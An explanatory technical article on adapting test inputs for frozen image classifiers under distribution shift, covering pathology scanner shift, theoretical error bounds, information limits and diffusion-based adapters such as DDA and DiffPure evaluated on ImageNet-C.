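# Adapting Test Inputs to a Frozen Classifier under Distribution Shift

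## Distribution shift and the choice of what to adapt

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, and it tends to do well on new data that resemble those examples and worse on data that do not. A mismatch between the training data and new data is called distribution shift. It arises, for instance, when a hospital buys another scanner or when fog settles in front of a camera. The owner can update the classifier, rebuild the pipeline so that old and new data look alike, or leave the classifier unchanged and alter each new input until it resembles the training data.

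Cancer detection on prostate biopsies shows how much performance a classifier can lose under distribution shift. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on 3,651 biopsies that a laboratory in Uppsala, Sweden, had digitised on a single scanner. They set its threshold for flagging cancer on slides from a Stockholm hospital, then applied the same threshold to slides from Stavanger, Norway, which came from a different laboratory and scanner model. The detector caught 98.5% of the cancerous slides from Stockholm and 51.8% of those from Stavanger.

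The detector still separated cancerous from benign slides in Stavanger, where its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.976. But the scores had shifted down together, so about half of the cancers fell below the threshold. Ji and colleagues then scanned a reference slide with patches of known colour on every machine, computed a colour profile for each scanner, mapped all images to one standard colour space and repeated the training. Sensitivity in Stavanger rose to 90.4%, while the AUC rose only slightly, to 0.982.

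The Stavanger slides differed in staining as well as scanner, so the scanner may not account for the whole loss. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. They passed the images through 14 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. AUC was largely stable across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, and a threshold that suited one scanner did not suit another.

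In the prostate case, the training data come from the Uppsala scans (the source domain), and the test inputs come from the Stavanger scans (the target domain), which have a shifted distribution. The domain gap is the difference between source and target data that lowers the classifier's accuracy. A frozen classifier is one whose parameters stay fixed after training.

Two scanners can produce visibly different images without creating a domain gap in this sense. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, a classifier of abnormal cell nuclei had a lower F1 score on images from a second scanner, falling from 0.71 to 0.39 on moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 on severe. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. But in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, the mean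 overlap between a model's tumour outlines and the reference outlines stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% across five scanners. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, found both patterns in one experiment on 14 soft-tissue tumour types. When training and test scanners differed, accuracy dropped noticeably with four of their seven models and stayed high with two, so an owner has to measure the gap for their own classifier.

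### Kinds of shift

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, sorts distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is an input and y is its true label.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) differs between source and target, while p(y | x), the relation of input to label, stays the same. A typical example is a scanner that renders pink tissue slightly purple, which changes the image but not the diagnosis.

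Under label shift, the class proportions, p(y), change but the appearance of each class does not. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes a prostate tool whose external test set had 109 malignant slides out of 150, and notes that the same sensitivity and specificity could produce a larger share of false alarms in a laboratory with less cancer. If both figures were 95%, about one alarm in fifty would be false when 73% of slides were malignant, as in the test set, compared with nearly one in three when 10% were malignant.

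Under concept shift, the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), changes while the input distribution, p(x), stays the same. For example, if a committee moves the border between two tumour grades, the same slide can receive a different grade.

An input adapter, a function that transforms a test input before it reaches the frozen classifier, may be able to correct covariate shift. It must make each target input resemble source data while preserving its label, which is possible only if the shifted input retains the information the classifier needs. For example, an adapter can easily remove a tint from a cell image, but it cannot recover nuclei that a blur has erased.

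The usual correction for label shift acts on the classifier's output. It multiplies the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its target proportion to its source proportion, then rescales the results to sum to one. Adapting the images would be a mistake because the images within each class have not changed, and an adapter would have to turn some malignant slides into benign ones to restore the source proportions. Concept shift requires new labels, or at least the new labelling rule, because the images themselves have not changed. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift.

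The scanner example fits the formal definition a little loosely. If no source image had the new tint, the source data give no evidence about p(y | x) for tinted images, so the claim that it "stays the same" rests on knowledge of how scanners work. One can also describe the change as a new p(x | y) with a fixed class mix, which Xiao and Snoek list separately as conditional shift.

Real targets also mix kinds of shift. Ji and colleagues' system graded tumours as well as detecting them, and they measured its agreement with pathologists by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pathologist who labelled the training data also graded the Stockholm test set, on which colour calibration raised kappa from 0.354 to 0.738. Local pathologists graded the slides from Stavanger and from Aarhus in Denmark, on which the calibrated system reached 0.619 and 0.452 respectively. Two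 pathologists grading the same samples typically reach a kappa of 0.5 to 0.7. Some of the lower agreement at these two sites may therefore come from differences between graders, a concept shift that colour correction would not remove.

### Where to intervene

Asymmetric adaptation changes only the target data, to fit the unchanged source data and classifier. The prediction f(x) becomes f(ψ(x)), where f is the frozen classifier and ψ is the input adapter. When ψ acts on raw inputs, it may be a fixed colour correction or a diffusion model that regenerates the image in the style of the training data.

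The same idea works on features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from the image. The layers before and after the correction all stay fixed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examines 11 frozen encoders for blood-cell images and finds results consistent with a large mean offset for each scanner, meaning that the features from one machine are all displaced in roughly the same direction. Re-standardising the features using their average and spread on the new scanner's data corrects that offset. But the average also moves when the class mix changes (label shift), so the same step can then erase real differences along with the scanner's.

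The method in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) needs only one scan at test time. It learns a correction from pairs of scans of the same tissue, then uses other regions of the slide as controls to estimate how far the scanner has shifted a region's features. Across two encoders and five scanners, this cut the average distance between target and source features by 16.3 to 38.5%, though a smaller distance does not necessarily make diagnosis more accurate. The correction also shifted source features that needed no correction. A variant anchored to the source reduced that unwanted shift by 47.7 to 83.6% and kept most of the reduction in distance.

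Model adaptation updates the classifier's parameters or statistics with target data. A mild form recomputes the averages and variances that some networks use to normalise their internal signals. Stronger forms adjust the weights by gradient descent. Because they have no labels to learn from, they need a substitute objective, commonly to make the predictions more confident. This can also make wrong predictions more confident, and Xiao and Snoek describe how such errors accumulate over successive updates.

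Symmetric adaptation moves both source and target data into a common representation or domain and trains or tunes a classifier for it. The colour calibration of Ji and colleagues is symmetric because they converted the training images too and trained the detector on the result. Their improvement from 51.8% to 90.4% is evidence that colour accounted for much of the gap, but does not show what correcting the Stavanger slides alone would have achieved.

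Some methods do not fit neatly into one category. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposes adding small modules to a pathology encoder and training them on matched patches of tissue from several scanners and stains, so that the features depend less on the scanner and stain. This changes the model to obtain a common representation. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) keep every original weight of a network frozen but attach small trainable branches to its layers, which push the features of corrupted images towards those of cleaner ones. This could be classed as asymmetric adaptation applied to features or as a light form of model adaptation.

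Changing the input risks producing hallucinated content, which is plausible detail that the adapter added, removed or altered without support in the true scene. In pathology, Ji and colleagues use the term for images in which a generative network unintentionally altered the shape of the tissue while normalising colour.

### What is available at test time

The true labels of the test inputs are assumed to be unavailable. Other conditions vary between deployments and often determine which method can be used, before accuracy is considered. The original training data may be available or may have stayed with the developer. Inputs may arrive one at a time or in batches, and the system may have to respond to each as it arrives (online) or may be able to wait for all of them (offline). It may also reset after every input or batch (episodic) or carry its changes forward (continual). Sabour and colleagues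 point out that adapting online to single inputs, with a reset after each, is more constrained than the alternatives.

Access to the classifier matters as much. Gradient-based updates require the weights and a way to compute the objective's gradient with respect to them, and a customer who uses the classifier through a vendor's interface has neither.

| Approach | Access to the classifier | Target data | Preparation |
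|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adapter on raw inputs | Usually only the ability to run it | One input is enough | Train a generative model on source data |
| New normalisation statistics | Internal layers of a suitable type | Usually a batch | Usually none |
| Gradient updates to weights | Weights and gradients | Usually a batch or a stream | None, or an auxiliary task during training |
| Common representation | Training or tuning for the new representation | Usually unlabelled examples before deployment | Labelled source data |

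Xiao and Snoek describe input adaptation as stable when target data are scarce or keep changing, because each input receives its own correction. However, many of these methods are slow because they refine an input over repeated steps. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also recommend input adaptation when the model's parameters cannot be accessed, but warn that restoring an input can remove content the task depends on. They generally advise updating only as much as the expected shift requires.

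### Why an owner keeps the classifier frozen

Regulation is one reason to adapt the input instead of the model. Ji and colleagues consider it infeasible to tune a diagnostic model at every new site, and they point to problems with medical device rules and with validating each tuned version's performance. A tuned model may also need tuning again, because a worn scanner part or a software update can shift the images again.

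The choice also depends on which components are shared and how much retesting a change would require. Many pathology systems now combine a large frozen encoder with a small classifier for each task. Changing the encoder alters the input of every classifier built on it, so each would need testing again. Retraining can also reduce accuracy on the original data. When Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from other hospitals to their training set, three of the seven models did slightly worse on slides from the original hospital.

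That experiment also provides the best argument against freezing the classifier. With those 121 labelled slides, four of the seven models improved by a statistically significant amount on outside slides. An owner who has labels from the target, the training data and permission to retrain should probably try retraining first. Freezing the classifier also doesn't avoid all revalidation, because an adapter changes the whole system's outputs. Ji and colleagues expect that a generative colour normaliser would itself need periodic retraining and revalidation at each site.

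### ImageNet-C

Much of the evidence on test-time adaptation comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at 5 levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include sensor noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. The source model is a classifier trained on clean photographs, and researchers commonly report its accuracy at severity 5, the harshest level. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from smaller images in fewer classes. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, Sabour and colleagues raised the accuracy of one network by 13.3 percentage points, to 74.9%, without using clean images or labels for the adaptation.

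ImageNet-C consists of labelled photographs that a program has corrupted in 15 ways, so the labels and the class mix do not change. It therefore isolates the kind of shift that an input adapter can address. A good score on it does not show that an adapter will work in a clinic with a different share of cancers or different grading habits, or with a new scanner, whose colour response may not resemble any of the 15 corruptions.

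## Why changing only the input can restore accuracy

Covariate shift moves inputs to regions where a frozen classifier misclassifies them, and an input adapter is meant to move them back. Learning theorists usually write the classifier as h, for "hypothesis". If we write the adapter as a, the adapted prediction f(ψ(x)) becomes h(a(x)).

### A sensor that reads too high

Suppose a sensor returns one number per object, and the objects belong to two equally common classes, low and high. In the source data, the readings are normally distributed around −1 for the low class and +1 for the high class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The classifier labels negative readings low and positive readings high. Its boundary at 0 is two standard deviations from each centre, so it is right 97.7% of the time, which is the best any classifier can do with these readings.

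A replacement sensor then adds 1.5 to every reading. The high class moves to 2.5, where the classifier almost never makes a mistake. The low class moves to 0.5, on the wrong side of the boundary, and only 15.9% of its readings are still negative. Accuracy over both classes drops to about 57.9%. The adapter a(x) = x − 1.5 restores each reading to what the old sensor would have given, which returns accuracy to 97.7% without changing h.

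Moving the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1.5 would have produced exactly the same predictions as correcting the input. With one number and one boundary, neither repair is much simpler than the other. In a deep network, the equivalent change may involve many parameters, while the input correction may still be as simple as removing a tint. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) applies similar reasoning inside the network. If the early layers can learn to extract the same edges from brighter or blurrier digits, the later layers should need no update, so the method retrains the network block by block, starting nearest the input. An input adapter makes the correction even earlier, before the first layer.

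### A bound on the added error

In the sensor example, the offset was known and the correction was perfect. The more general question is how closely adapted data must resemble source data for the classifier to regain its accuracy.

Let S be the joint distribution of source inputs and their labels, and let A be the joint distribution of adapted target inputs and their true labels. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Let E be the set of input-label pairs (z, y) for which h(z) ≠ y. Because h is frozen, E is the same set for both kinds of data. The source error is therefore S(E), the probability of E under S, and the error on adapted target inputs is A(E).

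The total variation distance TV(A, S) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and S assign to any single set of pairs. Since E is one such set,

|A(E) − S(E)| ≤ TV(A, S).

The distance is the smallest share of pairs that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. So if the distance is 0.05, the classifier's accuracy on adapted inputs is within 5 percentage points of its accuracy on source inputs.

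Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, discuss this inequality for unadapted target data, and the same argument holds with a(x) in place of x. They also point out that a common version is twice as loose as necessary because it uses the L1 distance, which is double the total variation distance. In their example, two distributions share 38% of their mass. The tighter version limits the rise in error to 62 percentage points, while the L1 version gives a limit of 124, which is uninformative because error cannot rise by more than 100.

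Even the tighter version is pessimistic, because it allows for a classifier whose mistakes fall where the two distributions differ most. Siry and colleagues derive a sharper bound that also uses the source error. In the sensor example, E has a probability of 2.3% under S, so the sharper bound is the largest probability that A assigns to any set whose probability under S is at most 2.3%. The table gives both bounds for the sensor with its offset of 1.5. The last three columns are in percentage points.

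| Amount subtracted | Offset left | Accuracy | Actual added error | Limit from total variation | Limit from Siry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 57.9% | 39.8 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 5.7 | 38.3 | 13.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 95.7% | 2.0 | 23.6 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adapter that removes four fifths of the offset recovers nearly all of the accuracy, even though the total variation distance is still 0.236. So while a small distance guarantees that accuracy returns, an adapter can also succeed when the distance is large.

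### Matching the inputs and keeping the labels

The distance between A and S mixes two possible faults. The adapted inputs may not look like source inputs, or they may look right and carry the wrong labels. To separate these, imagine a hybrid distribution M, which draws its inputs from the adapted data but assigns labels by the source rule, S(y | z). By the triangle inequality, TV(A, S) is at most TV(M, S) + TV(A, M). M and S differ only in their inputs, and M and A differ only in how labels attach to inputs. This gives

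added error ≤ TV(A(z), S(z)) + the average over adapted inputs z of TV(A(y | z), S(y | z)).

The marginal term, TV(A(z), S(z)), measures the marginal match, or how closely adapted inputs agree with source inputs when labels are ignored. The conditional term, the average on the right, measures label preservation, the condition that an adapted input's appearance indicates the original's true class just as it would for a source input. Suppose that source slides with a certain appearance are malignant 95% of the time, but adapted slides with the same appearance are malignant only 70% of the time. Those slides contribute a difference of 0.25 to the average. Only the class label enters the bound, so an adapter can do well on both terms and still invent details that have no bearing on the class.

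The split comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), who proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* for two classes and unadapted inputs, with the L1 distance as the marginal term. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that uses the total variation distance. Ben-David and colleagues concentrated on the marginal term because they expected the difference in labelling to be small in practice. That assumption is reasonable when the inputs are unaltered, since people usually agree on what a photograph shows wherever it was taken. It is less safe with an adapter, which creates a new input but keeps the old label.

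*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports a bound closer to the adapter's case. It compares source inputs with target inputs mapped back to the source, then accounts for the change in label probabilities. The bound assumes that the mapping is one-to-one. The derivation above also covers the many adapters that send several inputs to the same output or involve random steps.

A change in class mix sets a lower bound on the joint distance. An adapter changes inputs but not true labels, so A always has the target's class mix. If 50% of the source and 80% of the target are in the high class, TV(A, S) is at least 0.30 for every adapter. Even if an adapter makes the marginal term zero, the conditional term must be at least 0.30.

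The changed mix need not reduce accuracy by itself. In the sensor example with 80% high-class objects, subtracting the true offset of 1.5 still gives 97.7% accuracy, because the classifier errs equally often on both classes. An engineer who doesn't know the offset might estimate it as the difference between the average target and source readings. But the extra high-class objects raise the target average by another 0.6, so the engineer subtracts 2.1. This makes the averages equal, but accuracy is only 83.0%.

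Aligning unlabelled statistics can reduce accuracy on real data. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) tests CASTER, which estimates a stretch and a shift from the averages and spread of each target batch and uses them to move the source's class statistics to the target. This is the reverse of moving target inputs to the source. Across 307 test conditions on nine datasets, applying the correction every time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.35 percentage points relative to the frozen classifier. Applying it only when the fit passed a quality check raised accuracy by 1.69 points. The check detects fits that have failed, but it does not rank the usable ones by how much they will help.

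### What unlabelled data can reveal

Source inputs and adapted inputs are enough to estimate the marginal term without class labels. Ben-David and colleagues describe training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring its error rate e. With equal numbers of each, the estimated distance on the scale used here is 1 − 2e. If the second classifier can only guess, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is wrong 35% of the time, the distance is 0.30.

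The estimate covers only differences that the second classifier can express. Ben-David and colleagues note that no method can accurately estimate the full L1 distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. A low value therefore means this kind of classifier found little difference, and a more flexible one might find more.

The conditional term is harder because it depends on unavailable labels. Suppose the replacement sensor is also wired backwards, so it reports 1.5 − x instead of x. The low class is then at 2.5 and the high class at 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the unlabelled readings have exactly the same distribution as those from a sensor that is only offset by 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 matches the source marginal perfectly in both cases, but accuracy is 97.7% with the offset sensor and 2.3% with the reversed one. The two cases cannot be distinguished from any number of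 unlabelled readings. An adapter can also swap the classes itself while matching the source input distribution.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if one's assumptions about the shift uniquely determine p(y | x) there. This holds even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs. Estimating accuracy without target labels is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

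The same work proposes a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below the threshold equals the source error, then uses the share of target examples below it as the predicted target error. Across a range of real and synthetic shifts, it estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. It would fail on the reversed sensor because, after the subtraction, the readings match the source readings and so do their confidences. The estimator would predict an accuracy of 97.7% when the true accuracy is 2.3%.

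Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. They construct two target distributions with identical inputs that differ only in whether one region of inputs belongs to a certain class. A rule that uses no target labels behaves the same way on both, so to be reliable for every class on both, it must return needlessly large sets on one of them. More unlabelled data does not help because it adds no information about the labels.

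Some assumptions make the labels recoverable. Garg and colleagues give two examples, label shift and covariate shift in which the target inputs stay within the range of the source inputs. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for a broader family of shifts. The conditions are that the shift has a restricted form, every class occurs in the target, and no class's source distribution is a weighted combination of the others. In the sensor example, assuming that nobody reversed the wiring would be enough, but an engineer has to check the wiring to confirm this because the readings can't show it.

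The alternative is to label some target data. With 400 randomly chosen labelled inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a rare class requires labelling more inputs, because a random sample contains few examples of it. For the per-class thresholds that Han and colleagues study, the number of labels needed in each class grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving that error requires about four times as many labels.

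### Noise and lost information

Now suppose the replacement sensor has no offset but adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading. The classes stay centred on −1 and +1. Variances add, so the standard deviation within each class grows from 0.5 to √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12, and the classes overlap heavily. With the boundary at 0, accuracy is about 81.4%. By symmetry, 0 is still the best place for the boundary, so no classifier can do better on the noisy readings.

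No adapter can do better either, because for any adapter a, h(a(x)) is itself a classifier of noisy readings, and the best such classifier reaches 81.4% accuracy. Adding randomness to the adapter does not help, because the resulting accuracy is only an average over such classifiers.

An adapter could still give the noisy readings exactly the source distribution by replacing each one with the source reading of the same rank. The 90th percentile of the noisy data, for example, would become the 90th percentile of the source data. The marginal term would then be zero. But this replacement maps 0 to 0 and keeps the readings in order, so no prediction would change and accuracy would stay at 81.4%. The whole loss of 16.3 percentage points would then be in the conditional term, where it cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

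The general principle behind this limit is the data processing inequality, by which processing an observation cannot increase the information it carries about the thing observed. The inequality applies whenever the adapter's output depends on the true label only through the input. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that, for two classes, the best classifier of the processed input makes at least as many errors as the best classifier of the original. They add that this holds even if the processing step is a denoiser trained earlier on other images, because the denoiser's output still depends on this image's label only through the noisy image.

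A shift is reversible if some function recovers the source input from the target input. If the class mix and labelling rule are also unchanged, applying that function brings both terms of the bound to zero. A constant offset is reversible, and so is a tint that maps no two colours to the same colour. A shift loses information when it can map inputs with different labels to the same target input. For example, overexposing a photograph turns every part of the scene above a certain brightness the same white.

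Many real shifts do both. If the replacement sensor adds 1.5 and the noise, the frozen classifier gets 65.7% right, and subtracting 1.5 raises that to 81.4%. No adapter working from the same reading can recover the remaining 16.3 points of lost accuracy. But taking more readings can help. If the noise is independent each time, averaging four readings of the same object halves the noise's standard deviation and raises the best possible accuracy to 92.1%.

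### How prior knowledge helps an imperfect classifier

The data processing inequality limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier for the target, but a frozen classifier is often far less accurate than that. With the offset of 1.5, the best classifier of the new readings is still right 97.7% of the time, because the offset removes no information. The frozen classifier is right 57.9% of the time, so an adapter can recover up to 39.8 points. With pure noise, the frozen classifier happens to be the best one already, so the difference is zero.

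The adapter recovers the lost accuracy by using knowledge that is in neither the reading nor the classifier, such as the fact that the sensor reads 1.5 too high. This fact reveals nothing new about the object, but it lets the adapter convert the reading into the form that h was trained to handle.

A classifier trained on clean photographs may respond strongly to speckle because it never learned to ignore it. A generative model trained on the same photographs captures what they usually look like, including that isolated bright dots are rare and edges tend to continue. An image adapter can use this model to remove the dots, leaving the classifier with shapes that were already in the noisy image. When the noisy image is consistent with several scenes, the model can only produce a probable one, which may be wrong.

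Turgeman and Tirer show that processing the input can help even without distribution shift, if the classifier has learned from a limited number of examples. They study a classifier that assigns each high-dimensional input to the nearer of two estimated class averages. The processing step cuts the number of dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes, which one can learn from unlabelled data. For 2,000 dimensions cut to 1,000, with 100 training examples per class and class centres three standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 26% before processing and 20% after. The best possible error is 6.7% in both cases. Processing reduces the error by discarding directions that held only noise and made the estimated averages less accurate.

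They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding equal noise to the training and test images. They trained a denoiser on 15,000 clean, unlabelled images that the classifier never used. Denoising reduced the classifier's error, and the relative reduction was largest at intermediate training set sizes. A denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. In all these experiments, the researchers trained the classifier on processed data, so the results explain why processing can help but do not measure its effect on a frozen classifier.

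Under distribution shift, processing that brings test data closer to the training data should help a pretrained classifier if it also preserves the labels. Turgeman and Tirer regard it as obvious that bringing the data closer will help, but the reversed sensor is a counterexample if "closer" refers only to the inputs.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, tested an adapter called DDA with a frozen classifier on ImageNet-C. DDA uses a diffusion model, trained only on source photographs, that turns noise into images step by step. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 76.6% on clean ImageNet photographs and 18.7% on the most severe corruptions. DDA raised accuracy on these corruptions to 29.7%. The final prediction averages the classifier's confidence on the original and adapted images, so this result does not test h(a(x)) alone. DiffPure, a similar adapter designed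 to remove deliberate attacks on a classifier, lowered accuracy to 16.8%. Gao and colleagues explain that class and domain information are commonly entangled, which makes it hard to remove the corruption without losing the class information.

DDA leaves ResNet-50 46.9 points below its accuracy on clean photographs. Some of that gap may be due to information that the corruptions destroyed, and some must be due to the adapter failing to use what remained. Results for a newer network, ConvNeXt-T, help separate the two causes. DDA raised its accuracy from 39.3% to 44.2%, while Tent, which updates the model on batches of target images, reached 51.9% on shuffled batches of 64. In shuffled data, the other images in a batch carry no information about a given image's label. The corrupted images must therefore have held enough information for at least 51.9% accuracy, so lost information cannot explain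 the 7.7-point difference between the two methods.

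## Projecting inputs with a diffusion model

Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA) adds a limited amount of noise to a test image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise should hide the corruption, and because the model was trained only on source photographs, its output should look like one of them.

### How a diffusion model works

Training starts from a clean image x_0, which is a list of pixel values. A program mixes in Gaussian noise ε, in an amount that depends on a step number t:

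x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The values of ᾱ_t follow a schedule set in advance, falling from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x_t starts as almost the original image and ends as almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser, ε_θ, takes x_t and t as input and predicts the added noise ε. Its training loss is the squared difference between its prediction and ε. Training requires photographs but no class labels.

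Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, because the formula can be solved for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

When t is large, many different photographs could have produced the same x_t, and this estimate is a blurred average of them. The program therefore takes only a small step toward it, to a slightly less noisy image x_{t−1}, usually adds a little fresh noise, and makes a new estimate. The estimates get sharper as t falls. A run that starts from pure noise produces a new photograph, while one that starts from a partly noised test image keeps whatever the noise did not hide.

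### Why adding noise can help

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that adding noise to any two distributions of images at the same rate brings them closer together. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions, keeps falling until they coincide. With enough noise, corrupted and clean photographs become nearly indistinguishable.

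The sensor that reads 1.5 too high illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of adding noise. Within each class, its readings lie three standard deviations above the source readings, and the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart. The table gives the results of applying the noising formula to both sensors. The KL divergence compares source and target readings within one class, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

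| ᾱ | Source to target, in standard deviations | KL divergence | Low class to high class, in standard deviations | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 3.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 81.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 62.9% |

The noise shrinks the differences between the sensors and between the classes by the same factor, so by the time the sensors are hard to tell apart, the classes are too.

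Removing the noise afterwards would not correct the offset. A typical low-class object now gives a reading of 0.5, which is closer to the high class's source centre (1) than to the low class's (−1). A denoiser trained only on source readings will turn such a reading into a high one more often than not. Noising and denoising should work better when the shift is small compared with the differences between classes, or when it consists of fine detail that source data never contain, such as speckle.

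### DiffPure and deliberate attacks

Adversarial inputs fit the first description. An attacker makes changes to each pixel that are too small for people to notice but chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to remove such changes. It adds a small amount of noise to the image, runs the diffusion process in reverse to produce a clean image, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. In one demonstration on faces, the attack changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and DiffPure noised the image 30% of the way along the diffusion process.

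A second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the original clean one. With high probability,

distance ≤ size of the attack + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ grows with the amount of noise and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on it. The last two terms favour little noise, while the first theorem favours a lot, so Nie and colleagues argue that the best amount lies in between. The bound alone doesn't show that purification helps, since it is smallest when one adds no noise and leaves the attack in place.

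In the DiffPure paper's tests, the method was up to 5.44 percentage points more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points on ImageNet, than classifiers trained on attacked images. Such tests are difficult to do properly because the strongest attackers know about the defence and follow the gradient back through the whole system, which here includes dozens of denoising steps with random noise that changes on every run.

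Later, more thorough tests showed that an attacker who knows about the purifier can defeat it more often than the first results suggested. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analyses the existing test methods and recommends a more reliable procedure. *ADBM* (2024) judges the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and describes an attack that computes the full gradient and averages over many random runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%, and reports that a comprehensive re-evaluation found that researchers had overestimated the benefit of diffusion.

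This finding does not carry over directly to natural corruptions such as fog, which are not designed to exploit a classifier's weak points. DiffPure has a different problem with severe corruptions, which change an image far more than an attack does. The amount of noise that suits an attack may leave much of the corruption in place while still removing detail that the classifier needs.

### DDA step by step

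Gao and colleagues address this by using the test image as a guide throughout the denoising. DDA works as follows.

1. Add noise to the test image x_0 up to step N, which gives x_N.
2. At each step t, let the diffusion model propose a slightly cleaner image, and compute the current estimate x̂_0 of the fully clean one.
3. Shrink both the test image and the estimate by a factor D, then enlarge them again. This acts as a low-pass filter φ, which keeps broad shapes and shading and discards fine detail.
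4. Adjust the proposal to reduce the difference between the two filtered images: x_{t−1} = proposal − w · ∇‖φ(x_0) − φ(x̂_0)‖, where w sets the strength of the pull and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches 0.
6. Run the frozen classifier on the original and the adapted image, average the two sets of class probabilities and choose the class with the highest average.

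N must be large enough for the noise to hide the corruption and for the model to have enough steps to remove it. If N is too large, the noise also hides the object, and the model may produce a convincing photograph of something else. The guidance in steps 3 and 4 lets DDA use more noise than would otherwise be safe, because it keeps the result close to the broad layout of the original while the model replaces only the fine detail.

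This design assumes that the corruption is in the fine detail and the class information is in the broad layout. That is roughly true for speckle on a photograph of a dog, but false for fog, which changes the broad shading. The filter keeps the fog, so the guidance restores it at every step.

Step 6 is a safeguard for such cases. If the adapted image is harder to recognise than the original, the classifier will often spread its probability for that image over many classes, so the original's prediction will dominate the average. This fails when the classifier is confidently wrong about the adapted image.

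### Results on ImageNet-C

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on five classifiers and compared it with DiffPure and with MEMO, a model adaptation method that also handles one image at a time. MEMO makes several altered copies of the image, adjusts the classifier's weights so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident, and restores the original weights before the next image. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

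| Classifier | No adaptation | MEMO | DiffPure | DDA, adapted image only | DDA, averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 37.8 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 45.8 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

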